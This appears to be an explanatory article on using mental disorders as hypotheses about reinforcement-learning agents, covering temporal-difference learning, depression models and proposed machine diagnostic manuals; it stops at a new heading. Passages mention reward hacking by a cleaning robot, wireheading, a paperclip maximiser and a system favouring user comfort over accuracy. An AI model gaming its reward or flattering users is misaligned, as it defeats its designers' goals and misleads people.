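# Computer psychiatry: mental disorders as a source of hypotheses about reinforcement-learning agents

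## Reinforcement-learning agents and computational psychiatry

Computer psychiatry uses mental disorders as a source of hypotheses about what can go wrong in artificial agents. It reverses the approach of computational psychiatry, an older field in which researchers explain mental disorders with mathematical models of learning, inference and decision. Both fields draw heavily on reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Ideas can move between the two fields largely because the same few equations can describe a program that learns backgammon and a patient who presses keys for small sums of money in a laboratory.

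### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

A small robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches a socket worth 1 point and the run ends. If it turns right, it enters an empty corridor with a socket worth 2 points one step further on. The program steering the robot is the agent. The junction and the corridor are states, the turns are actions, and the points are the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "at the junction, turn right nine times in ten". The value of a state or an action is the total future reward the agent expects from it.

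Later rewards usually count for less. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, turning right is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 point on the left. With γ = 0.4, it is worth only 0.8, so the best policy is to turn left, even though the building and the agent's ability to learn are the same.

The agent has to discover these numbers. Suppose that it turns left on its first run and collects 1 point. If it then always takes the action with the highest estimate so far, it will keep turning left and never find the better socket. Designers therefore make the agent explore by picking an action at random some of the time, say on one run in ten. Exploration loses reward when the agent was already choosing the best action, and there is no general rule for how much is enough.

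Learning itself runs on the prediction error, the difference between the reward that the agent received and the reward that it expected. In the simplest case the rule is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the current estimate, r is the reward and α is the learning rate, the fraction of each prediction error by which the estimate moves. For the left turn, start with V = 0, r = 1 and α = 0.1. The prediction error is 1 and the new estimate is 0.1. On the next visit the error is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 0.19, then to 0.271, and it takes 22 visits to pass 0.9. With α = 0.5 it takes four. Faster is not always better, though. If the socket sometimes fails, an agent with α = 1 has an estimate that equals the last outcome and ignores everything before it.

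This rule is no help with the right turn, which brings no reward of its own. Temporal-difference learning solves the problem by including the value of the next state in the error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the state it enters. Suppose the robot turns right on every run and all estimates start at 0. On the first run the junction's estimate stays at 0, while the corridor's rises to 0.2, a tenth of the 2 points at its end. On the second run the robot again gets nothing for turning right, but it enters a corridor with an estimate of 0.2, so the error at the junction is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the junction's estimate rises to 0.018. Over many runs it approaches 1.8. Value spreads backwards from the reward one state at a time, and the agent never has to store the whole route. To choose between actions, the agent keeps a separate value for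 each action in each state, usually written Q, and updates it the same way.

An agent of this kind is model-free. It stores values but no information about where they came from, so it needs little computation but is slow to correct. If someone disconnects the far socket after the agent has settled on 2 for the corridor and 1.8 for the right turn, then with α = 0.1 it takes fifteen unrewarded runs before the value of turning right drops below the 1 point available on the left. A model-based agent stores what leads to what. Once its model includes the dead socket, it can simulate both routes and turn left on the next run. Adams, Huys and Roiser (2015), in *Computational Psychiatry*, illustrate the same difference with a rat looking for salty food in a maze. Model-free learning gives the rat a sequence of turns, which is useless if the route is blocked or if the rat is thirsty and doesn't need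 salt. With model-based learning, the rat knows the layout of the maze and the kinds of food in it, but each choice takes much more computation.

The robot's agent can keep its values in a table with one row per state, but an agent that works from camera images cannot, because it will almost never see the same image twice. Engineers replace the table with a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. The network takes an image as input and outputs a value for each action or, in some designs, the policy's probabilities directly. The prediction error now changes the weights, so what the agent learns from one image carries over to similar ones. These changes can also spoil the estimates for situations the agent has not met for a while, since those estimates depend on the same weights. A network may also learn less readily after many updates, whereas a table with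 a fixed learning rate learns as readily on its millionth update as on its first. This difference matters for the comparison with depression.

### From conditioning to dopamine

Temporal-difference learning grew out of the study of animal conditioning, and was only later found to match recordings from the brain's dopamine system. Programs that learn from reward are older still. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, dates the first simulation of such learning on a digital computer to 1954 and credits it to Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley.

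*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea's history in psychology. Early work on conditioning assumed that animals link whatever occurs close together in time. Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the 1960s ruled this out. He first trained the rats until one cue fully predicted the outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats did not learn to respond to the second cue, although it had accompanied the outcome just as reliably. This effect, known as blocking, makes sense if animals learn only from what they failed to predict. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula much like the simple rule above. Their model covered whole trials and did not represent time within a trial. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto added this in the 1980s, and the result was temporal-difference learning. Barto et al. (1990) still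 presented it as a model of classical conditioning that could also help solve engineering problems.

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the theory with recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques. Between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, did not change their firing after a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to appear. These responses match a positive, a zero and a negative δ, respectively. Later experiments tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. When Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, the rats learned about a cue that they would otherwise have ignored.

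Psychiatric researchers already suspected that dopamine was involved in addiction and schizophrenia, and the prediction-error account of dopamine gave them a formula for what it might be doing. One result was A. David Redish's 2004 model of addiction, in which learning never cancels the prediction error from a drug.

The match between dopamine activity and temporal-difference learning now looks weaker. Dudhabhate and Costa list dopamine neurons whose activity does not resemble a reward prediction error at all, and dopamine release that ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. A small change to the theory can explain the ramps. Evidence that dopamine supports learning without any reward is harder to explain, and they expect the framework to be greatly improved or dropped. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic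 activity*, still call it the dominant account of reward learning in the brain, while proposing a replacement. Even if temporal-difference learning turns out to describe dopamine poorly, it will still exactly describe the programs that engineers built with it.

### Fitting a model to a patient

Psychiatrists diagnose by symptoms. Adams and colleagues object that this helps clinicians agree on a diagnosis but doesn't ensure that the diagnosis corresponds to a single underlying condition. In *A Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making framework for understanding Mental Disorders*, Lee, Lee and colleagues report 227 possible combinations of symptoms for major depression alone. Computational psychiatrists instead look for differences in how patients learn and choose. As early as 1948, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, suggested that schizophrenia and similar disorders might lie in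 the way the brain processes information, with no visible damage to the tissue. Researchers now fit their models to the choices of individual people, one trial at a time.

Depression shows how this works. One of its main symptoms is anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, and people who report it tend to respond less to rewards in experiments. There are at least two possible reasons. The reward may count for less when it arrives, or the person may learn less from it. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, set out to separate these possibilities with a model that adds one parameter to the simple rule:

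δ = ρr − Q

Q ← Q + αδ

The new parameter ρ is reward sensitivity, or how much a person values a given reward. Suppose a key press always earns a reward of 1. The estimate rises to 1 if ρ = 1, but only to 0.5 if ρ = 0.5. Halving the learning rate instead makes the estimate rise more slowly to the same final value.

A second formula turns values into choices. When two options have equal values, the model gives each a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 raises the better option to about 73%, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. Reward sensitivity affects behaviour by changing the size of these differences. An agent that always took the option with the highest value would act as before if all its rewards were halved, since the order of the options would stay the same. Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make a person's actual sequence of choices most probable. Huys and colleagues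 also allowed for how well people followed the instructions and how sure they were of what they had seen.

The task is dull and rather clever. A face without a mouth appears on a screen, and for a tenth of a second it has a mouth, either 11.5 or 13 millimetres long. The participant presses one key for short and another for long. Correct answers for one of the two lengths earn a reward 75% of the time, and correct answers for the other 30% of the time. Nobody tells the participants about the difference, but healthy people drift towards the better-paid answer when they are unsure. (Lee and colleagues describe the odds in this experiment as shifting unpredictably. In the original task one answer simply pays better than the other.)

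Huys and colleagues pooled 392 sessions by 313 people from six earlier datasets. The participants included depressed patients, people with bipolar disorder, volunteers under threat of an electric shock, and volunteers who had taken a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors and at that dose probably weakens bursts of dopamine. People with higher anhedonia scores had lower fitted reward sensitivity, but the study found no such relation for learning rates. Pramipexole mainly lowered the learning rate, as expected if dopamine carries the prediction error, though that finding comes from only 24 people.

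The comparison between patients and healthy people is less certain. If the two groups differ, the data strongly favour a difference in reward sensitivity over one in learning rate. But allowing a difference in either parameter improved on a model with no group difference by a factor of three at most, which is weak evidence. The parameters are also somewhat hard to tell apart, because a person with a low ρ or a low α takes a long time to develop a preference for the better-paid key. Huys and colleagues checked for this by rerunning their analysis on 70 simulated datasets, and the link between anhedonia and reward sensitivity mostly held up.

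A larger analysis, *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022), came to a different conclusion. It covered 27 studies with 3,085 people, 1,242 of them patients. The studies had used different tasks and models, and no parameter appeared in all of them. Pike and Robinson therefore used each study's fitted models to simulate how its participants would have chosen in five new tasks, then fitted a common set of models to the simulated choices. Patients had a higher estimated learning rate for punishments than controls, by about 0.11 standard deviations, and a very slightly lower one for rewards. The analysis found no robust difference between the groups in how much outcomes mattered to them.

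An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation is small, and it depends on the method. When Pike and Robinson ran a conventional meta-analysis on the same studies, neither of those learning rates differed clearly. Patients' choices did follow their estimated values less strictly, which modellers call a lower inverse temperature. In many tasks this is hard to distinguish from lower reward sensitivity, because someone to whom rewards matter half as much can make the same choices as someone who chooses more erratically. Pike and Robinson acknowledge that their simulations recovered differences in sensitivity poorly, so their null result does not refute Huys and colleagues. The populations also differed, because Pike and Robinson included anxiety disorders.

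*Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* reports nearly the reverse of the 2013 pattern. Among depressed participants, more anhedonia went with a lower learning rate and a higher sensitivity to outcomes. *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* raises a more basic worry about the method. Its participants with depression and anxiety had flatter learning curves, which the study attributes to a preference for different strategies. A researcher who fitted only the standard model could have read the same curves as a low learning rate, because fitting can only account for behaviour using the parameters in the model.

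In *Developing algorithmic psychiatry via multi-level spanning computational models*, Halassa, Frank and colleagues (2025) write that in much of the field's successful work, researchers fit a model, look afterwards for the parameters that best distinguish patient groups, and draw no strong conclusion about mechanism. Anyone who wants to apply a reinforcement-learning model of depression to a machine therefore has several to choose from, which place the fault in different parts of the agent.

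## The argument for applying psychiatry to machines

Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Centre for the Unknown in Lisbon, proposed applying psychiatry to machines at a New York University symposium, which NYU's *Canonical Neural Computation* dates to 16–18 March 2018. The programme, NYU's *Canonical Computation in Brains and Machines*, lists his talk as "Serotonin and the regulation of neural inference and learning". He used it to discuss depression and hallucinations in machines, and admitted at the start that this might seem a bit odd, according to The Next Web's *Let's not accidentally build depressed robots* (2019). In a later interview with the journal *Science*, he explained that computational psychiatrists assume they can learn about patients by studying algorithms such as reinforcement learning. He wanted to "reverse the arrow", and asked why the things that go wrong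 in patients wouldn't also go wrong in an AI.

He made the argument conditional on what serotonin does, in a passage that The Next Web's *Future AI may hallucinate and get depressed* (2018) quotes in full. Depression and hallucinations appear to depend on serotonin, a chemical that carries signals across large areas of the brain. Serotonin may be just a biological quirk, in which case its failures have no bearing on computers. But if it helps to solve a problem that intelligent systems have in general, machines might have a similar function, which could also go wrong.

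In Vice's *If AI Thinks Like a Human It May Get Depressed*, Mainen describes depression as an inability to adapt to change, as when someone cannot cope with the disabilities left by a severe injury. On his account, serotonin, which his experiments on mice had linked to surprise, normally helps the brain drop outdated beliefs. A machine might need a similar control, which might also lock it into old patterns. Mainen wrote about the idea in the *Guardian* the same year, in "What depressed robots can teach us about mental health".

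Part of this idea holds even if serotonin is a quirk. Mainen also speculated, in Axios' *AI might need a therapist, too* (2018), that a robot could show signs of depression if its learning rate were too low for it to adapt to its surroundings. The robot in the previous section needed 22 visits to bring its estimate for the 1-point socket above 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.1, and would need 230 with a rate of 0.01. A badly chosen learning rate is enough to cause this slow adaptation, without any counterpart of serotonin. However, engineers already tune learning rates and hardly need psychiatry to identify this problem.

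### The steps of the argument

The general argument doesn't depend on any one brain chemical. Eric Schulz and Peter Dayan give the fullest version of it in an article that cites Mainen's *Guardian* piece as a forerunner, *Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020). In outline it runs:

1. An agent in a complex, changing world that it only partly knows cannot work out the best course of action exactly.
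2. It therefore has to use approximations, whatever it is made of.
3. Approximations fail in characteristic ways.
4. Some mental disorders are failures of this kind.
5. Machines that use the same approximations in similar surroundings can therefore fail in the same ways.

The argument's first premise, that an agent in a complex environment cannot compare every possible course of action, is its safest. A robot that meets 40 two-way junctions in a row, each leading somewhere new, has about a trillion routes to compare, even without allowing for dead sockets or people moving the furniture. Faster computers can compare more routes, but there is still a limit.

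The fourth premise is the working assumption of computational psychiatry, and it may hold for some disorders and fail for others. The weakest point, though, is the word "same" in the conclusion. The difficulty of the problem ensures that every agent will sometimes fail but doesn't determine how, just as two students who run out of time in an exam may lose marks on different questions. Schulz and Dayan reply that humans and machines can converge on similar solutions, such as shortcuts, hard-wired responses and several decision systems working in parallel. The overlap is closer for reinforcement-learning agents, because researchers model patients with the same equations that engineers use to run the agents.

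Three claims can rest on this argument, and they need different amounts of evidence. The most modest is that disorders suggest hypotheses about machines. A researcher reads that some patients learn too little from good news, checks whether an agent can get into a comparable state, and drops the idea if it can't. A bolder claim is that machines will develop disorders, which requires the approximations to match and the failure to occur in systems that people build for other purposes. The boldest claim is that clinical treatments will carry over. Gulf News' *Will future AIs be victims of depression?* credits Mainen with the suggestion that robots may benefit from antidepressants. The drugs themselves can't work on robots, because they act on proteins that no robot has. At most, an engineer could imitate a drug's effect on a patient's learning, and would need to know what that effect is.

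Mainen's conditional statement is enough to support the modest claim, but it would support the bolder one only if serotonin solves a general problem and machines come to solve it in a similar way.

### Wrong problem, wrong environment, wrong solution

Schulz and Dayan organise their argument around three levels of description from the vision researcher David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system is solving, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For the robot at the junction, the problem is to collect as many points as possible, the procedure is to update estimates using prediction errors, and the physical parts are the chips and motors. Schulz and Dayan expect people and machines to share many faults at the first two levels and far fewer at the implementational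 level, where people have neurons and machines have semiconductors.

Schulz and Dayan then sort bad decisions into three kinds, following earlier work in psychiatry by Quentin Huys, Dayan and others. In one kind, the agent is solving the wrong problem. Their examples come from science fiction and philosophy, including Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. In Axios, the computer scientist Vahid Behzadan gives a more everyday example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward every time it finishes tidying up. It can earn more by making messes and clearing them away than by keeping the room clean, even if its learning and planning are sound. The human parallel is a kind of anxiety. If someone's overriding aim is to avoid catastrophe, caution that looks unreasonable to other people may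 be the correct answer.

An agent may also be in the wrong environment, with habits that suited another one. Schulz and Dayan describe an experiment by Wayne Hershberger in which a cup of food moved away from chicks at twice their speed when they approached it, and towards them when they walked away. Chicks have a built-in tendency to approach food, which is useful almost everywhere except in that apparatus. For machines, Schulz and Dayan retell a famous story, which they warn may be apocryphal, about a neural network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to recognise cloudy weather, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Their better-documented example is a set of language-processing methods that often took one sentence to be the negation of another merely because it contained an extra word. That rule worked well on the training data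 because the extra word was usually "not".

A mismatch of this kind can be hard to correct, because an agent's habits affect what it experiences. Schulz and Dayan cite a study in which children who had found an experimenter unreliable waited much less time for a promised reward. They ask what happens to a child who moves from an unstable home to a stable one. A child who never waits can't find out that promised rewards now arrive.

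The robot can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it learned its way around while the far socket was dead, so it assigns a value of 1 to turning left and 0 to turning right. Someone then repairs the far socket, which is worth 2 points. If the robot still picks a direction at random on one run in ten, it turns right about once in twenty runs. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it needs 19 right turns before the value of turning right passes 1, which takes nearly 400 runs. If its designers switched off exploration at the end of training, it will keep turning left indefinitely, even though no part of it is broken.

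Finally, an agent may be solving the right problem and know its environment, but still reach the wrong solution because it can't do all the computation. People who stop thinking early to save effort make systematic errors, and programs that stop computing early may do the same. The choice between model-free and model-based learning is a similar compromise, and Schulz and Dayan cite research that links several psychiatric disorders to relying too much on one or the other. Since each method has its own drawbacks, they think artificial systems should have both, and that problems should be expected when one is used for tasks that suit the other.

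These categories overlap, particularly for anything that learns. Moutoussis, Story and Dolan (2015), in *The computational psychiatry of reward*, give the example of a foreign accent. Childhood tunes the brain so thoroughly to the sounds of one language that an adult can rarely pronounce another like a native. Where only a native accent is acceptable, one could say that a normal childhood had damaged the brain. They conclude that no firm line separates a diseased decision-making system from one that is merely adapted to a different environment.

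Schulz and Dayan study bad decisions but not the feelings that go with them because, they say, scientists still disagree about the status of emotions even in animals. They describe this choice as pragmatic and a little cowardly. It simplifies the comparison, but it leaves out much of what brings patients to a clinic. Anhedonia, for instance, becomes a smaller effect of reward on choice, regardless of whether anything feels flat.

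Leaving out what patients report also makes behaviour harder to interpret. Moutoussis and colleagues imagine someone with two buttons, one of which delivers a piece of jellied eel 40% of the time and the other 60%. If the person presses both equally often, they may be unable to tell the frequencies apart, or they may not care for jellied eel. A psychiatrist can ask the person which it is. Asking a simple reinforcement-learning agent isn't useful, but an engineer can read its reward function and stored values, which a psychiatrist can't do with a patient.

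### The safety agenda

Researchers concerned with AI safety reached a similar idea through different reasoning, some of them before Mainen's talk. Ashrafian's *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?* starts from the possibility that machines will become conscious, sentient and rational. They would then have minds, which can become dysfunctional. This argument depends on machines becoming conscious.

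*A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy, 2018) attributes to Ashrafian a version of the argument without that requirement. It borrows the philosophical zombie, a being that acts exactly like a person but may have no experience at all. A robot like this must be prone to the same abnormalities as people because it acts as they do. This is true only by definition, so it gives an engineer no reason to expect such abnormalities in a robot that cleans floors and doesn't imitate people. The 2018 paper also cites a 2015 symposium paper by D. J. Atkinson, which covered the psychopathology of intelligent machines and the cyber-security of autonomous systems, as another general argument for studying the subject.

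Behzadan and colleagues make a more practical argument of their own, that AI systems are becoming too complex for engineers to prove in advance which states a system can reach and how to control it. Nobody predicts human behaviour by calculating what each neuron will do. People who deal with human misbehaviour work at several levels, from neuroscience to psychiatry and criminology, and Behzadan and colleagues want AI safety to do the same. They suggest that a reinforcement-learning agent could develop something like addiction when a policy repeatedly brings high rewards but works against the agent's long-term objectives, or something like depression or post-traumatic stress after a run of extremely negative rewards. They also describe wireheading, in which an agent pursues the reward signal instead of what it was meant to measure, as delusional and addictive behaviour.

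The paper by Behzadan and colleagues is a research agenda and contains no experiments, though they soon tried to produce addiction in an agent that played the video game Snake. They call for researchers to build formal models of disorders in AI, with simulators for testing them, and to learn to diagnose and then treat such disorders. They define a disorder roughly as a change in a system's own thinking and behaviour that harms its core long-term objectives or the society around it. As they acknowledge, this definition covers almost any AI system that pursues the wrong goal. It therefore makes psychopathology relevant to nearly all of AI safety but explains little about any one failure.

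They also reverse the history when they write that the brain's dopamine system inspired temporal-difference learning. This matters for the argument because engineers took the algorithm from theories of how animals behave and did not copy a part of the brain whose disorders might carry over.

### Diagnostic manuals for machines

Behzadan and colleagues divide diagnosis into detecting abnormal behavior in a system and classifying the abnormality. To detect it, they would adapt the statistical methods used to find intruders in computer networks. They also suggest questioning the system, as a psychiatrist would, and examining its internal states, as a brain scan does. To classify it, they want a catalogue of experimentally verified disorders, an AI counterpart to the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM).

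Schulz and Dayan had a similar book in mind and called it "DSM5c". They were most interested in what it would contain that the human one doesn't. Machines escape fatigue, boredom and ageing, but they have weaknesses of their own:

- They start with too little built in. The chicks' tendency to approach food is a nuisance in one apparatus and a great help everywhere else, and many learning programs have nothing like it.
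- They cope badly with damage, while a brain keeps working as many of its parts change or die.
- They cope badly with rare events. Some control programs act less when they are uncertain, which is sensible until the uncertainty grows so large that the program stops acting, and therefore stops learning. Schulz and Dayan say that trading programs can shut down in this way when buying and selling rise sharply, which makes the market swing further.
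- They make mistakes faster and on a larger scale than a person can. A set of flaws discovered in 2020 in one small software library potentially affected hundreds of millions of devices.
- They have few social instincts, so that in their dealings with people they may behave in ways that would count as a personality disorder in a human.

The last point was a judgement about the machines of 2020. Five years later, *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025), the nearest thing so far to the manual that Schulz and Dayan imagined, included something close to the opposite. Its "Parasitic Hyperempathy" describes a system that puts the user's emotional comfort ahead of accuracy. The paper lists 32 disorders, many with Latin names, under seven headings. Most concern language models and advanced agents. They range from inventing plausible falsehoods ("Confabulatio Simulata") to getting caught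 in pointless loops of reasoning ("Obsessive-Computational Disorder") and discarding human values altogether. Nell Watson and Ali Hessami compiled the list from the research literature and published reports of strange behaviour by AI systems. They present it as a vocabulary and acknowledge that they didn't develop it through quantitative experiments.

Classifying by behaviour is an odd choice, since computational psychiatrists object to the DSM for grouping disorders by symptoms. Watson and Hessami chose it because other people already classify AI failures by technical cause. Their list gives presumed causes for each entry, but they don't use these to decide where the entry goes. Schulz and Dayan hoped that a manual for computers could start from a sounder basis than symptoms, with faults sorted by problem, environment and solution. They conceded that it would still need some statistical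 grouping, because both the networks and their training data are too complex to do without it.

*M-CARE* (2026), a collection of 20 case reports on AI models in a standard clinical format, takes the other side and classifies the cases by causal mechanism. It contrasts this with the system of the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham, who sorted fevers by whether they came and went or persisted, regardless of cause. *Model Medicine* (2026) also draws on the DSM, and gives operational criteria for conditions such as "Canalization Rigidity Disorder". It describes repairs in medical terms too, comparing methods for editing particular facts in a model's weights to targeted therapy, and full retraining on new examples to chemotherapy, because retraining affects the whole system.

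A diagnosis is useful in medicine when it helps a doctor predict something that the symptoms alone do not reveal, such as how the illness will develop or which drug will help. The diagnoses in the machine manuals have so far shown little of this predictive value. For example, calling weight editing a targeted therapy doesn't help researchers predict when an edit will work.

### Treatment at each level

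When a program's behaviour depends on millions of weights in a neural network, nobody knows which ones to change by hand. This answers an objection that Schulz and Dayan acknowledge, that psychotherapy for a program sounds slightly ridiculous because whoever wrote the program could presumably rewrite it. Engineers have fairly limited tools, which Schulz and Dayan arrange by Marr's levels.

At the computational level, an engineer can try to correct what the agent maximises, but this is difficult for the same reason that it went wrong. Changing what the agent expects of the world, by giving it different experience, is easier. This matters most for an agent that chooses its own experience, like the robot that always turns left, because somebody has to send it right often enough for the new reward to change what it expects.

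At the algorithmic level, the adjustable settings include the balance between model-free and model-based choice, how rewarding the agent expects its surroundings to be, and how quickly it expects them to change. An engineer can reset these directly, whereas a therapist has to work on them indirectly. Human drugs act at the lowest level, on the physical brain, yet they relieve problems that patients describe in psychological terms. Schulz and Dayan find it remarkable that such imprecise treatments work at all. They speculate that an artificial agent that has become rigid might benefit from a comparable boost to its reward processing, which would give it evidence against its old habits.

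Behzadan and colleagues propose two treatments. One is to retrain the agent in controlled situations, as in behavioural therapy. The other is to alter its reward signal from outside, which they compare to medication. They reject switching the agent off and starting again when it has learned things worth keeping. They also warn against deleting its bad experiences from memory, because the change could spread and leave behaviour worse than before. These worries are reasonable for neural networks, which use the same weights in many situations. Altering the reward signal has a further risk that the comparison to medication does not make obvious. It changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so an engineer could remove a symptom by giving the agent the wrong goal.

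Some early evidence supports retraining. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reports that simulated anxiety and post-traumatic stress outlasted the settings that had caused them and receded under graded exposure. Unlike clinicians, engineers can also copy the agent, treat the copy, and discard it if the treatment fails.

### What an analogy can show

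The most general objection is that an analogy can suggest a conclusion but cannot confirm it. The philosopher Mary Hesse explained how scientific analogies work in her 1963 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, using the comparison between gas molecules and billiard balls. The features they share, such as moving and colliding, form the positive analogy. Features they do not share, such as the balls' colours, form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the features that nobody has yet assigned to either group. These features produce new predictions, and a scientist has to test each one before relying on it.

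The positive analogy between patients and reinforcement-learning agents includes learning from prediction errors, weighing later rewards against immediate ones, and choosing between stored values and planning. The negative analogy includes many differences, such as agents' lack of hormones, a childhood, a family or a body to keep alive. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) quotes neuroscientists who think that brains and AI have diverged but remain worth comparing. Whether a particular disorder has a counterpart in an agent belongs to the neutral analogy until someone tests it.

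Medicine has a precedent for moving from resemblance to evidence. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Marc-André Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recall that in 1958 the psychiatrist Philip Connell described 42 patients with amphetamine psychosis, which he could not distinguish from paranoid schizophrenia. The resemblance alone made amphetamine psychosis only a candidate model of schizophrenia. Solomon Snyder later made the stronger argument that the two conditions probably shared a mechanism, because the same drugs relieved both.

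Schulz and Scheuber turn this into a demanding standard for machines. A researcher must show that the machine's history caused the change, that only a process shared with people explains it, and that one theory of the human process fits it better than rival theories do. They applied the standard to 43 published studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or induced a comparable state in one. Most compared the machine with an identical copy without that history, which meets the first requirement. Only three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none of those tests was conclusive.

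Schulz and Scheuber are concerned with using machines to learn about people, which requires a higher standard than using psychiatry to find faults in machines. If a theory of depression leads an engineer to a fault in an agent, the fault is real whether or not depression works that way. Borrowing the treatment as well requires the higher standard, because a treatment that works on one mechanism may do nothing for another that merely produces similar behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber also find a difficulty with language models, which may have read thousands of descriptions of how a depressed person answers a questionnaire and can reproduce them without sharing any process with the person. Agents that learn by trial and error, such as the robot at the junction, avoid this difficulty because they have read no such descriptions.

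The analogy is also weak on the psychiatric side. Computational psychiatry is young, and Dayan's own laboratory says that the field is grappling with test-retest reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when researchers repeat it on the same person. If someone's fitted learning rate is 0.2 on Monday and 0.5 on Friday, it may reflect the week more than the person, and it is a poor basis for a theory of their illness. The studies of depression already conflict on which parameter is at fault. An agent's parameters are often known exactly because an engineer set them, so experiments on agents can be reliable even when the clinical findings behind them are not. But if a researcher picks one of several conflicting clinical models and finds that an agent with the corresponding setting behaves badly, the researcher has learned what the setting does but has not shown that psychiatry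 was a good way to choose it.

### What counts as a disorder

Even behaviour that closely matches a human disorder might not deserve to be called one. Behzadan and colleagues list the "four Ds" that clinicians commonly use as signs of disorder: deviance from the norm, distress, dysfunction and danger. The first two are hard to apply to machines. Deviance requires a population to deviate from, and a thousand copies of the same faulty agent don't differ from one another. Distress requires something that can suffer. However, the definition of mental disorder that Behzadan and colleagues take from the American Psychiatric Association doesn't require distress, because it also accepts disability, a higher risk of death or a serious loss of autonomy. They interpret autonomy as the pursuit of objectives, so a machine that feels nothing can qualify. This interpretation is convenient for their argument,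 but for a patient, autonomy has more to do with running one's own life.

Jerome Wakefield's well-known definition is harder to apply to machines. He holds that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction, in which a mechanism in the person fails to do what evolution shaped it to do and the failure harms the person. For a machine, the designer's purpose could stand in for evolution, but harm has no such easy substitute. Schulz and Scheuber leave open whether a machine can be harmed, so they treat an induced state in a machine as at most a model of a disorder's process.

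Dysfunction is harder to define when the agent's goal is what has gone wrong. Moutoussis and colleagues say that within computational psychiatry a disorder entails obtaining less reward than one could. By that standard, an agent that has seized control of its own reward signal is healthy, because no other policy would bring it more reward. Its designers would disagree and could say, in Schulz and Dayan's terms, that it is solving the wrong problem, but then somebody outside the agent has to decide which problem is the right one. Moutoussis and colleagues similarly write that the point at which a person's eccentric reasoning becomes a disorder is often a matter of cultural judgement. They also insist that psychiatry is a branch of medicine rather than engineering, and exists to relieve suffering.

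The safest term is "disorder-like behaviour", which means behaviour that resembles a symptom and implies nothing about illness or suffering. News reports tend to drop such careful wording, however. Watson and Hessami state that their framework is analogical and that machines do not, as far as anyone can tell, suffer from mental illness. El Cronista still covered their work under the headline *Científicos descubren que las IA pueden tener enfermedades mentales* ("Scientists discover that AIs can have mental illnesses"). In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025) points out that newspapers also often compare AI agents to psychopaths, usually without explaining the comparison. She proposes working out which properties the two share, starting with the absence of moral emotions.

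Fear of anthropomorphism can also lead to mistakes. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes how it once led psychologists to deny that animals have complex minds, until research on apes, crows and octopuses showed that they had been too cautious. This history is a good reason to keep investigating what AI systems are like, but it isn't evidence that a robot with a low learning rate is sad. A team that believed the robot was sad might try to comfort it when they should be changing its learning rate.

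Engineers already have names for many of these failures. They call the cleaning robot's trick reward hacking and a mismatch between training data and later use dataset shift. Watson and Hessami accept "hallucination" as the usual word for their Confabulatio Simulata and say they want to put it in context rather than replace it. Schulz and Dayan's article is open to the same complaint, because psychiatric reasoning discovered none of its machine failures. They come from computer science, incidents that had already made the news, or fiction and thought experiments.

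The best argument for applying psychiatry to machines is that clinical thinking can separate faults that produce the same behaviour. A robot that keeps turning left towards the near socket may have a reward function that overrates that socket. It may have learned in a building where the far socket was dead, and then stopped exploring. Or it may be learning about the repaired socket too slowly for anyone to notice. An engineer would have to rewrite the reward function in the first case, send the robot to the far socket in the second, and raise the learning rate in the third.

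## Depression as a failure to keep learning

Depression was Mainen's main example of a disorder that machines might share, and he describes it more as a problem of learning than of mood. In Vice, he says serotonin neurons, which many people associate with happiness, seem to send a message that is "not good or bad, but more 'oops' or surprise". In depression, on his account, this message fails to dislodge outdated beliefs. Mainen thinks the most common antidepressants (SSRIs) and psychedelics such as psilocybin relieve depression by making the brain more plastic, or readier to change.

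If a low learning rate could have a similar effect on a robot, as he suggests, then agents that run for a long time in changing surroundings should sometimes stop adapting, and a higher learning rate should get them adapting again. Agents do sometimes stop adapting, but often for reasons that a higher learning rate can't fix.

### The cost of learning fast

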